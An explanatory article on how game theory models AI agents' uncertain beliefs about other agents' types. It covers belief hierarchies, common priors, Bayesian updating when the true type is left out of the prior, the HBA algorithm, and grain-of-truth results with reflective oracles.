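# How AI agents can represent uncertain beliefs about the types of other agents

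## What is an agent's type, and why do beliefs about types nest?

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, an agent's *type* is everything private to it that affects its choices: its preferences, its information and its beliefs about the other agents. John Harsanyi introduced types in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) for situations in which the players don't fully know the game they are playing. Most real dealings are like this. Firms rarely know each other's costs, negotiators rarely know how badly the other side needs a deal, and AI systems that trade or negotiate for people face the same uncertainty.

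A buyer and a seller are haggling over one item. Each is either patient, meaning that a week's delay matters little to it, or impatient. Each knows whether it is patient but is unsure about the other agent, its *counterpart*. The buyer would like to know whether the seller is impatient, since an impatient seller has more reason to accept a low price today. But an impatient seller may still refuse if it thinks the buyer is about to give in, so the buyer also needs to estimate what the seller believes about the buyer. What the seller expects of the buyer depends in turn on what the seller thinks the buyer believes about the seller, and so on with no natural stopping point.

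When a player is unsure of the other's payoffs, Harsanyi called the player's probability distribution over those possible payoffs a first-order expectation. A second-order expectation is a distribution over the other player's possible first-order expectations, and so on without end. This infinite sequence is called a *belief hierarchy*. Harsanyi thought this regress was the basic reason the theory of such games had made so little progress by the 1960s.

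Higher levels of belief can change an agent's choice. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows this with a market-entry game. An entrant is strong or weak, and the incumbent, who cannot tell which, decides whether to fight or accommodate it. Against a strong entrant, the incumbent gets −1 from fighting and 1 from accommodating. Against a weak one, it gets 2 from fighting and 1 from accommodating. If the incumbent expects both types to enter, it fights exactly when its probability for "strong" is below 1/3. A weak entrant gains 2 if the incumbent accommodates and loses 2 if the incumbent fights, so it should enter only if it thinks accommodation is more likely than not. The weak entrant knows its own type, but it must estimate whether the incumbent's probability for "strong" is above or below 1/3.

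### A finite table for an endless hierarchy

The way out of the regress is to describe beliefs about types and let the beliefs about beliefs follow. A *type structure* lists a set of types for each agent and assigns to each type a belief about whatever is unknown, including the counterpart's type. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Games*, a set of course notes, writes the belief of type $t_i$ as $p_i(\cdot \mid t_i)$, a probability distribution over an outside state of the world and the other players' types together. The haggling example needs no outside state, and two types for each agent make four rows. Suppose that patience tends to come in pairs, because in a slow season both sides have time:

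| Type | Probability that the counterpart is patient | Probability that the counterpart is impatient |
|---|---|---|
| Patient buyer | 9/10 | 1/10 |
| Impatient buyer | 3/10 | 7/10 |
| Patient seller | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Impatient seller | 1/8 | 7/8 |

Now read off what the patient buyer believes. Its first-order belief stands in its own row: 9/10 that the seller is patient.

To get the patient buyer's second-order belief, we replace each seller type with that type's row. The patient buyer believes with probability 9/10 that the seller assigns 3/4 to the buyer being patient, and with probability 1/10 that the seller assigns 1/8. On average, the patient buyer expects the seller to assign a probability of about 0.69 to the buyer being patient.

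The third-order belief comes from one more substitution, with the buyer's rows substituted into the seller's. With probability 9/10, the seller believes there is a 3/4 chance that the buyer puts 9/10 on a patient seller and a 1/4 chance that the buyer puts 3/10 on one. With probability 1/10, the seller believes those chances are 1/8 and 7/8. The fourth level and every even level after it require substituting the seller's rows again. Four independent numbers determine the infinite hierarchy, because each row refers to types that already have rows of their own.

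### Revising a belief, and what a belief rules out

Agents learn about each other as they deal. *Bayes' rule* is the standard recipe for revising a belief on evidence: multiply the old probability of each type by the probability that this type would have produced the evidence, then rescale so that the results sum to one. For a type $t$ and evidence $e$,

$$P(t\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid t)\,P(t)}{\sum_{t'}P(e\mid t')\,P(t')}.$$

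Suppose the patient buyer makes a low offer, which a patient seller would accept with probability 0.2 and an impatient seller with probability 0.8. If the seller accepts, the buyer multiplies the prior probability of each type by that type's probability of accepting, which gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the patient type and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the impatient type. The probability of an impatient seller therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. If the buyer had started with a probability of zero for the impatient type, it would have stayed at zero no matter how many low offers the seller accepted.

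It therefore matters what a belief excludes at the start. The *support* of a belief on a finite set is the set of possibilities to which it gives positive probability. A belief has *full support* on a set if it rules out nothing in that set, so the set always has to be named. All four rows above have full support on the counterpart's two types, patient and impatient, but none has full support on the *beliefs* that a counterpart might hold. For example, the patient buyer gives probability zero to a patient seller who gives probability 1/2 to the buyer being patient, because the table contains no such seller. To let the buyer give that seller positive probability, a modeller has to add a third seller type with its own row and extend both of the buyer's rows to cover it.

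A belief can lack full support even when there are only two types. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) gives an example with two AI agents and a state of the world that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In state 1 both agents are of type H. In state 0 one is H and the other is L, with either assignment equally likely. An agent of type H therefore assigns probability 2/3 to its counterpart being H and 1/3 to its being L. An agent of type L knows that the state is 0, so it assigns probability 1 to H and 0 to L. That belief has full support on {H} but not on {H, L}.

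If the L agent then met convincing evidence of a second L, applying Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. Harsanyi noticed that his own formula for conditional beliefs likewise has no clear meaning when the denominator is zero. He didn't have to solve this problem, because he only needed the formula in the other direction. But an agent that has to act after the surprise needs some way to revise its beliefs. Lexicographic probability systems, which add an ordered list of backup distributions to the first, are one attempt to provide this.

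### From unknown games to unknown types

In Harsanyi's argument, a player may not know the physical results of the available strategies, how the players value those results, or which strategies a player has. He reduced the last kind of ignorance to the others by treating a strategy that a player lacks as one with a payoff so low that the player would never choose it. All uncertainty about the rules then becomes uncertainty about payoffs. He combined the private parameters of a player's payoff function and the parameters of that player's own probability distribution over the unknowns into a single "attribute vector". The possible values of that vector are the player's types.

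The key step is to treat an agent's type as the result of a lottery. In Harsanyi's example, two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs. He replaced their game with one that begins with four chance events. Two determine the firms' costs and financial resources, and the other two determine how much each firm learns about its rival. Each firm sees the results that concern itself and knows the odds that govern all four. Both firms now know the rules of the game, but each misses some of the chance results, just as a card player can't see the other hands. Game theorists already had tools for analyzing games of this kind.

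The odds of this lottery are the *common prior*: a single probability distribution over combinations of types, from which every agent's belief follows by updating on its own type. Harsanyi also pictured it as a draw of players from populations with mixed attributes, which makes the haggling table easy to recover. Imagine 100 pairs of buyers and sellers:

| | Patient seller | Impatient seller |
|---|---|---|
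| Patient buyer | 45 | 5 |
| Impatient buyer | 15 | 35 |

A patient buyer knows it is in the top row, where 45 of the 50 sellers are patient, so it assigns probability 9/10 to the seller being patient. An impatient seller knows it is in the right-hand column, where 5 of the 40 buyers are patient, so it assigns probability 1/8 to the buyer being patient. The other two rows of beliefs are calculated the same way.

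This agreement is not guaranteed, because a two-by-two structure has four free beliefs, whereas a prior over its four cells has only three free numbers. The beliefs of the two buyer types and the patient seller fix the prior's proportions at 45 : 5 : 15 : 35. A common prior therefore requires the impatient seller to assign probability 1/8 to a patient buyer. If that seller assigns 1/2 instead, the type structure is still usable and every type still has a belief hierarchy, but no common prior exists. Harsanyi called such games inconsistent and showed in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* (1968) that the prior in a consistent game is essentially unique.

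A common prior in effect rules out differences of opinion that do not come from differences in information. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two agents share a prior, and their revised beliefs about an event are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), then those beliefs must be equal. Garrido-Merchán illustrates why the theorem requires common knowledge. Four states are equally likely, and the event is "state 1 or state 2". Ann can tell only whether the state is in the first pair or the second. Bob recognises states 1 and 4 but cannot tell 2 from 3. In state 2, Ann is certain of the event and Bob gives it probability 1/2, although they started from the same prior. This does not contradict Aumann's theorem, because neither agent knows what the other believes. Ann cannot rule out state 1, where Bob would also be certain of the event, and Bob cannot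 rule out state 3, where Ann would be certain that it had not occurred.

Whether agents should share a prior is a separate question. The lottery story assumes that the players exist before they know their own types, which Harsanyi conceded was unrealistic. The MIT notes likewise say that in applications there is often no such earlier stage, and each player starts with an infinite hierarchy of beliefs. Lipman (2003) calls the possible worlds other than the actual one "fictitious constructs" that serve to clarify the actual one. On this reading, a prior over those worlds need not represent beliefs that anyone ever held, and one cannot defend it by appealing to a shared past.

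The theory of types does not require a common prior. Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi a version in which every type is a separate player. The haggling game would then have four players. Each would pick a strategy, and a lottery would then select one buyer and one seller to play. Harsanyi noted that this construction still works when the players' beliefs fit no common prior. The common prior is therefore an additional restriction on beliefs, and it needs its own justification.

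### A type structure with nothing left out

Every small table leaves out some hierarchies of beliefs, as with the missing third seller. One can keep adding rows, but it is not obvious that this process ends, since the counterpart may be unsure about each new type too. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, proved that a single game of the kind Harsanyi defined can represent all of his infinite hierarchies. The set of all types in that game is called the *universal type space*.

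Bergemann and colleagues build a version for AI agents. An agent's type has three parts: the actions it is able to take, its payoff function, and its belief hierarchy. They define the possible beliefs level by level. With one counterpart $j$, a belief of agent $i$ at level $k+1$ is a probability distribution over the state of the world $\Theta$, the counterpart's feasible actions $\mathscr{A}$ and payoffs $\mathcal{U}_j$, and the counterpart's beliefs at level $k$:

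$$H_i^{k+1}=\Delta\big(\Theta\times\mathscr{A}\times\mathcal{U}_j\times H_j^{k}\big),$$

where $\Delta$ stands for "all probability distributions over". At the bottom, $H^0$ contains a single element, so that a first-level belief concerns only the state and what the counterpart can do and wants. They keep only hierarchies that are *coherent*, meaning that the levels agree with each other wherever they overlap. The patient buyer passes: its second-order belief gives a total of 9/10 to patient sellers, the same as its first-order belief.

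A complete coherent hierarchy of beliefs is equivalent to a single belief about the state and the counterpart's complete type. An agent's type, which consists of its hierarchy, abilities and payoffs, therefore already includes its beliefs about the counterpart's type. The type space is closed in the sense that there is no further level to add.

Mertens and Zamir also proved that a game with finitely many states of the world can approximate any game of this kind, which partly justifies using small tables in place of the full object. They relied on topological assumptions, which roughly define which beliefs are close to one another. *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* (Heifetz and Samet, 1998) showed that a universal space exists without these assumptions, using only the theory of probability measures.

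The completeness of the universal type space can leave a game without a solution. The usual solution is a *Bayesian equilibrium*, in which every type does the best it can, given its belief, against what the other agents' types do. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) cites an example by Friedenberg and Meier of a game with finitely many actions that has no Bayesian equilibrium on the universal type space. The paper shows that an equilibrium exists for a wide class of games if there is one reference distribution, independent across the agents, such that no agent gives positive probability to any event that has zero probability under the reference distribution. The universal type space does not by itself impose this condition on beliefs.

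Bergemann and colleagues treat the universal type space as a benchmark for AI agents and do not claim that present systems contain anything like it. They also drop the common prior, but they assume a condition related to full support, namely that an agent does not rule out events that the system's designer considers possible. Any program that models its counterpart's model of itself has to stop after finitely many levels, so it holds at best a truncated belief hierarchy.

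### Three uses of the word "type"

Loosely, an agent's type is its preference, such as a seller's impatience. This definition is enough for many problems in economics.

In the full sense, an agent's type includes its beliefs as well as its preferences. The H and L agents both prefer the higher of two actions by the same amount, so they count as different types only because they know different things. An outsider can detect this difference with a method from Bergemann and colleagues, who ask each agent to report its type, then score the report by how well the belief belonging to that type predicts the other agent's report. If types included only preferences, there would be no prediction to score. When the other agent is honest, an H agent expects a score of 5/9 for telling the truth and 1/3 for claiming to be L. An L agent expects 1 for telling the truth and 7/9 for claiming to be H.

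Much work on AI agents uses "type" even more narrowly, to mean a *candidate policy*. A policy is a rule that takes what an agent has observed so far and returns probabilities for its next action. A crude example is "refuse two offers, then take anything above 40". An agent that is unsure of its counterpart can list such policies, assign each a probability, and revise the probabilities by Bayes' rule as the counterpart moves. This is convenient because a policy directly supplies the term $P(e\mid t)$ that Bayes' rule requires, but it leaves out the preferences and beliefs behind the counterpart's behaviour. A patient seller and an impatient seller who is sure that the buyer will give in may follow the same rule today, then act differently as soon as the impatient one learns that it was wrong about the buyer. An agent can work out this change if its types include preferences and beliefs, whereas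 a list of policies can only anticipate it if somebody has already written it into the rules.

### Where a trained agent keeps its beliefs

A trained agent is a program, today usually a neural network, that learns its policy by repeatedly adjusting numerical parameters in response to examples or rewards. Garrido-Merchán translates Harsanyi's scheme into this setting term by term. An agent's type is whatever it alone receives at the start of an episode, such as its goal, its capability or its system prompt (the standing instructions to a language model). The common prior is the sampler that draws these types during training. A trained agent can act on this prior without anyone having programmed it in. In the market-entry game, for example, an incumbent has reason to learn to accommodate if 60 per cent of the entrants it trains against are strong, and to fight if 20 per cent are, even though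 no individual entrant has changed.

An agent can represent its current belief about a counterpart explicitly or implicitly. VariBAD, a method for agents that face an unknown task, learns to produce an approximate probability distribution over the possible tasks and feeds it to the policy. In dealings between agents, the counterpart's policy takes the place of the task. RL², an earlier method for the same problem, has no separate component for beliefs. Its network carries information forward in its *activations*, the internal numbers it computes as it processes each new observation, and any belief it has is implicit in them.

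If an agent's probabilities are explicit, an observer can see which types it has ruled out by checking for zeros. If they are implicit, the observer has to infer the agent's beliefs from its behaviour or decode them from its activations, and may find nothing that deserves to be called a belief about types, let alone a belief about another agent's beliefs. Bergemann and colleagues write that "we simply don't know" whether present AI agents hold sophisticated higher-order beliefs.

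## What happens when the true type was left out of the prior?

A belief about types can go wrong in two ways that look alike at first. An agent may think the true type very unlikely, or it may have given that type no probability at all. Bayes' rule repairs only a belief that is merely too low, and the odds form of the rule makes this easy to see. The odds of a type are its probability divided by the probability of all the alternatives together. Each observation $e$ multiplies them by a *likelihood ratio*:

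$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(e\mid t)}{P(e\mid \text{not } t)}.$$

Suppose an agent gives a type a prior probability of one in a million, and each observation is twice as probable under that type as under the alternatives. The odds start at 1 to 999,999 and double with each observation.

| Observations | Probability of the type, from a prior of one in a million | Probability of the type, from a prior of zero |
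|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.999 | 0 |

Suppose the true type has a prior of one in a million and each observation doubles its odds. Twenty observations multiply the odds by 1,048,576, which brings them just above even. A prior of one in a billion would need only ten more observations, but a prior of zero stays at zero however many observations the agent makes.

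An agent that has left out the true type can still become very confident in a wrong one. Suppose the buyer from the haggling example makes the same seller a low offer every week for 100 weeks. The buyer still lists only the patient type, which accepts with probability 0.2, and the impatient type, which accepts with probability 0.8, but the real seller accepts with probability 0.6. Each acceptance multiplies the odds of "impatient" by 4, and each refusal divides them by 4, so 60 acceptances and 40 refusals multiply the odds by $4^{20}$, or about a trillion. The buyer began at 9 to 1 against "impatient", but its odds are now more than 100 billion to one that the seller accepts 80 per cent of low offers.

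### Planning against a list of types

*Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination* (HBA) is a general algorithm for acting on such a list. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy introduced it in 2013 for agents that have to deal with strangers. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) examines when HBA's beliefs are right and what happens when they are wrong. In HBA, a "type" is only a candidate policy, which experts can write by hand or software can generate from the rules of the game or learn from records of past play.

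HBA keeps a posterior over the listed types and uses it to calculate what each of its own actions is worth. With one counterpart and a single unchanging situation, the expected payoff of action $a$ after history $H$ is

$$E(a\mid H)=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta\mid H)\sum_{b}\pi(b\mid H,\theta)\,Q(a,b\mid H),$$

$$Q(a,b\mid H)=u(a,b)+\gamma\max_{a'}E(a'\mid H,a,b).$$

Here $\theta$ runs over the listed types, $b$ over the counterpart's possible actions, and $\pi(b\mid H,\theta)$ is the probability that type $\theta$ would choose $b$. The immediate payoff is $u(a,b)$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later payoffs count. The first line corresponds to Harsanyi's equilibrium for games with types and the second to Richard Bellman's equation for planning over time, which is where the algorithm gets its name.

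Suppose the buyer gains 60 if the seller accepts a low offer and 30 if the seller accepts a high one. Both listed types always accept a high offer, and a week's delay reduces any gain by a tenth. The buyer starts with probability 0.9 on "patient", so it expects the seller to accept a low offer with probability 0.26. If the buyer looks only one step ahead, it offers high, because the high offer is worth 30 and the low offer is worth 0.26 × 60 = 15.6. If it looks two steps ahead, it offers low, because it can still offer high next week if the seller refuses, and this plan is worth 15.6 + 0.74 × 0.9 × 30, or about 35.6. Neither listed type walks away after a low offer, but if the real seller does, the buyer earns nothing and gets no second observation to learn from.

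HBA updates the agent's belief within each simulated future, so it accounts for what an action might reveal and needs no separate rule for experimenting. This works only if the prior includes the true type. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of agents, actions and states, so practical versions stop at a fixed depth or sample some of the possible futures.

### When the posterior converges

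Albrecht and colleagues first assumed that the list contains the true type. The usual posterior multiplies the probabilities that a type assigned to each of the counterpart's actions. With this posterior, HBA's predictions of future play converge to the true probabilities if the counterpart keeps the same type and every listed type starts with positive probability.

An agent can predict a counterpart's behavior correctly without learning its type. In one example, the counterpart cooperates as long as the agent does. If the agent defects, the counterpart switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 under one type and 0.5 under the other. After the switch, both types behave identically, so the agent predicts perfectly but gets no further evidence about which type it faces.

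The product formula fails if the counterpart changes type between rounds. Suppose type A always plays action A, type B always plays action B, and a coin flip picks the type in each round. Once the agent has seen both actions, the observed history has probability zero under either type, so the posterior is zero divided by zero. The *sum posterior* instead adds the probabilities over the rounds, so a single contradiction no longer eliminates a type. It correctly learns the coin flip's probabilities.

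The sum posterior gets some easy cases wrong. If the counterpart always plays A, and the alternative type picks A or B at random, the true type scores 1 in every round and the alternative scores 1/2. The sum posterior stays at 2/3 for the true type and 1/3 for the alternative, whereas the product formula would converge on the truth. Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior converges to the true distribution of types if the average overlap between the types' actions and the average randomness in those actions both fall to zero over time. They recommend lists of types with little overlap anyway, since near-duplicates waste computation. The condition on randomness is harder to arrange, because a counterpart with good reasons to bluff at random will keep doing it.

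With several counterparts, types may be correlated. If two counterparts always have different types, the sum posterior gives probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations, including the two that never occur. A third formula assigns probabilities to whole combinations and learns the correlation under the same two conditions, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. All three formulas multiply the evidence by the prior, so a type with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever the evidence.

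### How much the prior matters when the list is complete

Albrecht and colleagues tested how much the prior matters when the list of types includes the true one and evidence comes in quickly. They used 78 repeated games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes from 1 to 4. They gave HBA ten types, including the true one, and tried ten methods for setting the prior. HBA played either a randomly generated type for 100 rounds or one of two simple learners that tried to model HBA for 10,000 rounds.

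HBA often identified the true type within 3 to 5 rounds, and in most cases within 20. The choice of prior still produced statistically significant differences in long-run payoffs, with every kind of type and opponent in the study. The authors attribute this to different priors leading to different opening moves, to which the opponent adapts. By the time HBA identifies the opponent's type, the two may have settled into a pattern that HBA can't find a way out of within its planning horizon. Planning further ahead sometimes reduced the effect of the prior, but sometimes increased it because a longer horizon can reveal differences between types that a shorter one misses.

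A prior that favoured types HBA could earn a lot against tended to raise HBA's own payoff. A prior that favoured types that would themselves do well tended to raise the opponent's payoff, the total payoff and the fairness of the split. A prior that favoured a random half of the types had no consistent effect compared with a uniform prior. The experimenters chose the opponent independently of the prior, so the successful priors worked by changing how HBA opened, and a designer who picks a prior for this reason is choosing a strategy more than estimating the opponent's type.

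Every prior in the study gave every type a positive probability. Even the random prior gave each type in the disfavoured half a probability of 0.0001. The experiment therefore measures the effect of misjudging the probabilities of types on a complete list, which is a milder problem than omitting a type.

### Detecting that every listed type is wrong

Leaving out the true type is sometimes harmless. In another example from the paper, the agent has to pick the same side as a counterpart that alternates left, right, left, right. The agent's list has one type that always picks right and one that repeats left, right, right. Both are wrong, but both predict "right" in the second round, so the agent completes its task by then at the latest. If its only listed type instead alternates right, left, right, left, the agent picks the wrong side in every round and never finishes. The paper proves that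 an incomplete list does no harm if it leads the agent through equivalent situations with the same probabilities as full knowledge would. Software can check this condition, but the check needs the true types as an input, so it helps a designer running simulations but not an agent in the middle of a negotiation.

To detect that the true type is missing from its list, an agent has to compare the counterpart's behaviour with what the listed types predict. The posterior doesn't help, because it only compares the listed types with each other. The buyer whose odds favour "impatient" by 100 billion to one should have expected about 80 acceptances in 100 weeks, with a standard deviation of 4. It saw 60, which is five standard deviations too few. The buyer can notice this mismatch without knowing the true type.

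Albrecht and colleagues turned this kind of check into an algorithm for counterparts whose behaviour may change with the history:

1. Merge the listed types into a single prediction, weighted by the posterior. Rejecting the merged prediction then means rejecting the list together with the beliefs about it.
2. For each past round, draw an action from the prediction. This produces an artificial record of what the counterpart might have done if the prediction were right.
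3. Score the real and artificial records for how well they fit the prediction. One of the scores divides the predicted probability of the action taken by that of the most probable action, then averages over rounds.
4. Draw many more artificial records to learn how large a difference in scores arises by chance. Reject the prediction if the real difference would be very improbable; the authors used a threshold of 0.01.

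The experiments covered 1,000 interactions of 10,000 rounds each, with a correct hypothesis in half of them and a wrong one in the other half. Against agents that followed fixed sequences of random probabilities, the algorithm often judged the hypothesis correctly in close to 100 per cent of the rounds, with 2, 10 or 20 available actions. Fifty artificial records were enough, and a round took less than 10 milliseconds. The choice of score mattered, however. A score that compared only overall action frequencies could hardly detect wrong hypotheses, since all these random behaviours average out to the same frequencies.

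The results were much more mixed when the counterparts reacted to the agent. The algorithm still mostly accepted correct hypotheses, but it often failed to reject wrong ones, because it can only test how the counterpart responds to what the agent actually does. If a seller differs from the listed types only in how it answers a threat, and the buyer never makes one, no test of their past dealings can reveal the difference. When the experimenters let the agent act at random, detection improved significantly, especially for counterparts controlled by decision trees. It remained relatively poor for those controlled by small neural networks, some of which had nearly identical action probabilities. In a real negotiation, acting at random can also hurt the agent's own outcome.

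An agent that rejects the types in its prior still doesn't know the true type. It can propose new types or fall back on a cautious plan, such as the action with the best worst-case payoff.

### Why no prior gives every type positive probability

Any list of possible seller types leaves some out. For example, among sellers who accept each low offer with some fixed probability $p$, there is one type for every number between 0 and 1. This set is *uncountable*, meaning that no list, even an infinite one, contains all its members.

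No probability distribution can give every seller in an uncountable set a positive probability. At most ten sellers can have probability 1/10 or more, and in general at most $n$ can have $1/n$ or more, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. Any seller with positive probability meets the $1/n$ threshold for some $n$, so we could list all such sellers by going through these finite groups in order. An uncountable set doesn't fit on a list, so nearly all of its members have probability zero.

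For these sellers, that does no harm. The buyer can spread its belief evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, which gives each exact value of $p$ probability zero but every stretch of values a positive probability. After 60 acceptances in 100 weeks, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 61/102, or about 0.6, that the seller will accept next time. The exact type still has probability zero, but the buyer's belief has concentrated on nearby types that behave almost identically. The earlier buyer went wrong because its list had nothing between 0.2 and 0.8.

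Policies in general don't have neighbours of this kind. Two policies can agree for a thousand rounds and then do opposite things forever. There are also uncountably many policies, even if we count only deterministic ones, since each infinite sequence of acceptances and refusals is a policy. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that it is usually impossible to define a useful prior over all strategies in an infinite game.

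One can restrict the prior to policies that a computer program can carry out. Each program is a finite text, so all programs can be put on an infinite list, and a prior can give every one of them positive probability. A common choice, the *Solomonoff prior*, gives weight $2^{-K}$ to a program whose shortest description takes $K$ bits. Roughly, a type of $K$ bits then needs about $K$ observations that favour it 2 to 1. The 20-observation example fits this rule, since a prior of one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits. A policy that takes a kilobyte to describe would need about 8,000 such observations. Programs can approximate these weights from below, but no program can calculate all of them exactly.

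This prior includes every policy that a program can carry out, but an agent that plans against it may itself follow a policy that no program can carry out. If so, two agents with this prior would each have left out the other's policy.

### Beliefs that leave room for each other

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Kalai and Lehrer worked out what agents can learn when the prior includes the true type. Their players repeat the same game forever. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the result assumes that each player knows its own payoffs, sees every action the others take, holds independent beliefs about the other players' strategies, and plays whatever is best given those beliefs. The central condition, *absolute continuity*, requires every player's belief to give positive probability to any event that has positive probability under the strategies the players really use.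 A player meets this condition if it gives some positive probability to the strategies the others actually follow. Game theorists say such beliefs contain a *grain of truth*.

Under these assumptions, the players' predictions become arbitrarily accurate, and their play comes to resemble an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing its strategy alone. The players do not need to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational. But absolute continuity is stricter than good forecasting requires. The buyer with an evenly spread belief learns to predict a seller with $p=0.6$, yet violates the condition because the event "the long-run share of acceptances is exactly 0.6" is certain in reality and has probability zero under the buyer's belief.

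The theorem does not show where suitable beliefs come from, but they are easy to construct in small cases. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both are better off if both cooperate. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a set of policies that each cooperate until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then always defect. Whatever prior a player holds over this set, its best response is to cooperate until it expects the other to defect soon, then defect for good. This response is also in the set, so two such players have a grain of truth about each other. A program can handle this example easily because one number describes each policy.

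Adding just "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, can break this construction because the best response may then fall outside the set. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is predicting. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large set of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

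### Nachbar's argument against rich beliefs

John Nachbar argued in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) that the problem may have no satisfactory solution. Albrecht and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that, in some games and under certain conditions, players with beliefs about each other's behaviour cannot predict correctly and play optimally at the same time.

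Matching pennies shows how such a conflict arises. Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin, and Ann wins if the sides match while Bob wins if they differ. Suppose Ann follows a deterministic rule that is optimal given her beliefs about Bob. Bob might work out Ann's next move from her rule and show the other side. If he does this and Ann gave that possibility positive probability, she will learn to predict his moves almost perfectly. She will then expect to lose every round under her rule, although she could win at least the next one by turning her coin over. This contradicts the assumption that her rule is optimal, so she must have given Bob's rule probability zero.

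Bob's rule is just Ann's rule plus one reversal, so it is hardly more complicated than hers. The same problem therefore arises for any set of deterministic rules that contains the reversal of each of its members. The argument doesn't depend on the players' computing power, so faster machines would not solve the problem. Randomising would help Ann, because Bob cannot reverse a coin flip that hasn't happened yet.

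### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues propose a solution that puts randomness exactly where the contradiction would occur. In the theory of computation, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions an ordinary program may not be able to answer. Their oracle takes a program, an input and a fraction $p$, and answers whether the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than $p$. It is *reflective* because the program may itself consult the oracle.

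Bob's trick then becomes a program that asks a reflective oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of the answer. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. The reflective oracle instead answers "yes" half of the time and "no" the other half, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. This is consistent because the oracle has to be right only when the true probability is above or below the threshold $p$ in the question, which here is 1/2. When the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

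Programs with this oracle can carry out only countably many policies, so a prior can give each of these policies positive probability. They include every ordinary computable policy and an optimal response to each such prior. An agent can respond optimally by asking the oracle which of its actions has the higher value and, when the values are equal, following the oracle's random answer. Each agent's prior can therefore give positive probability to the other's actual policy. Deterministic optimal policies also exist, but they are typically not among the policies these programs can carry out, which is why the argument about Ann and Bob does not apply to this construction.

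Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the 2016 paper's authors, found that the paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They provide one for infinitely repeated games with computable payoffs. If every player uses a suitable prior over this set of policies and plays optimally, play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium. Unlike in the 2016 paper, players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, but they must still share the same oracle.

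A grain of truth does not guarantee good behaviour if the agents don't know what game they are playing. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies without knowing it. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. Each agent's prior gives positive probability to the truth, but a very high probability to never receiving any reward again if it departs from its routine. Neither experiments, so both continue forever, although either could do better. The 2016 paper replaces optimal planning with *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. The agents then experiment enough that the probability that each is playing an approximate best response converges to 1. The result assumes bounded rewards, finitely many actions and observations, a computable environment and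 a computable rule for discounting the future.

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that one is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce an endless series of approximations that converge to it. Their program assigns rough answers to the first few questions, checks them for consistency, then refines them and adds more questions, backtracking when it reaches a dead end. It never indicates when an answer is accurate enough to act on. Leike and colleagues describe the solution as purely theoretical.

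### Agents that also predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to agents that are also uncertain about their own behaviour. In the earlier constructions, the agent is outside the environment it predicts and acts on. Here, each hypothesis describes a complete *universe* that includes the agent and the other agents, and the agent predicts both its own actions and its observations.

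An agent's own choice can then be evidence about what a similar counterpart will do. Suppose two identical programs play a single prisoner's dilemma. Under standard game theory, both should defect, because neither choice causes the other. An agent of the new kind cooperates because it expects its copy to reach the same decision. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this is rational, and the framework relies on the view that such evidence should count.

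These agents meet the grain-of-truth condition if the true universe is among their hypotheses. Their predictions then converge to the truth, and their play converges to what the authors call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent acts approximately optimally given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its behaviour correlates with that of others. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a best response to what the others actually do.

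To satisfy the condition, Meulemans and colleagues use a prior that covers all computable universes and favours those with short descriptions. Two similar agents take fewer bits to describe together than two unrelated ones, so a counterpart built from the same base model as the agent starts with a higher probability than an unrelated one of equal complexity. By the rule of thumb above, the agent should need fewer observations to recognise such a counterpart.

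The paper presents these agents as idealised and as a possible standard for practical ones. No program can run the construction exactly, because it relies on reflective oracles and a prior over all computable universes. A designer who replaces that prior with a finite list of universes again gives probability zero to every counterpart the list leaves out.

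## How can a belief treat a type as possible but infinitely unlikely?

An agent that finds a type far-fetched can give it a small positive probability or a probability of zero. Zero rules the type out for good. With a positive probability, the type affects every decision, and can determine one by itself if the possible loss is large enough. A third option is to keep the type on a second list, which the agent consults only when the first list leaves a choice open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* draws the distinction behind this idea, which is that a player can consider a state possible and still give it a probability of zero.

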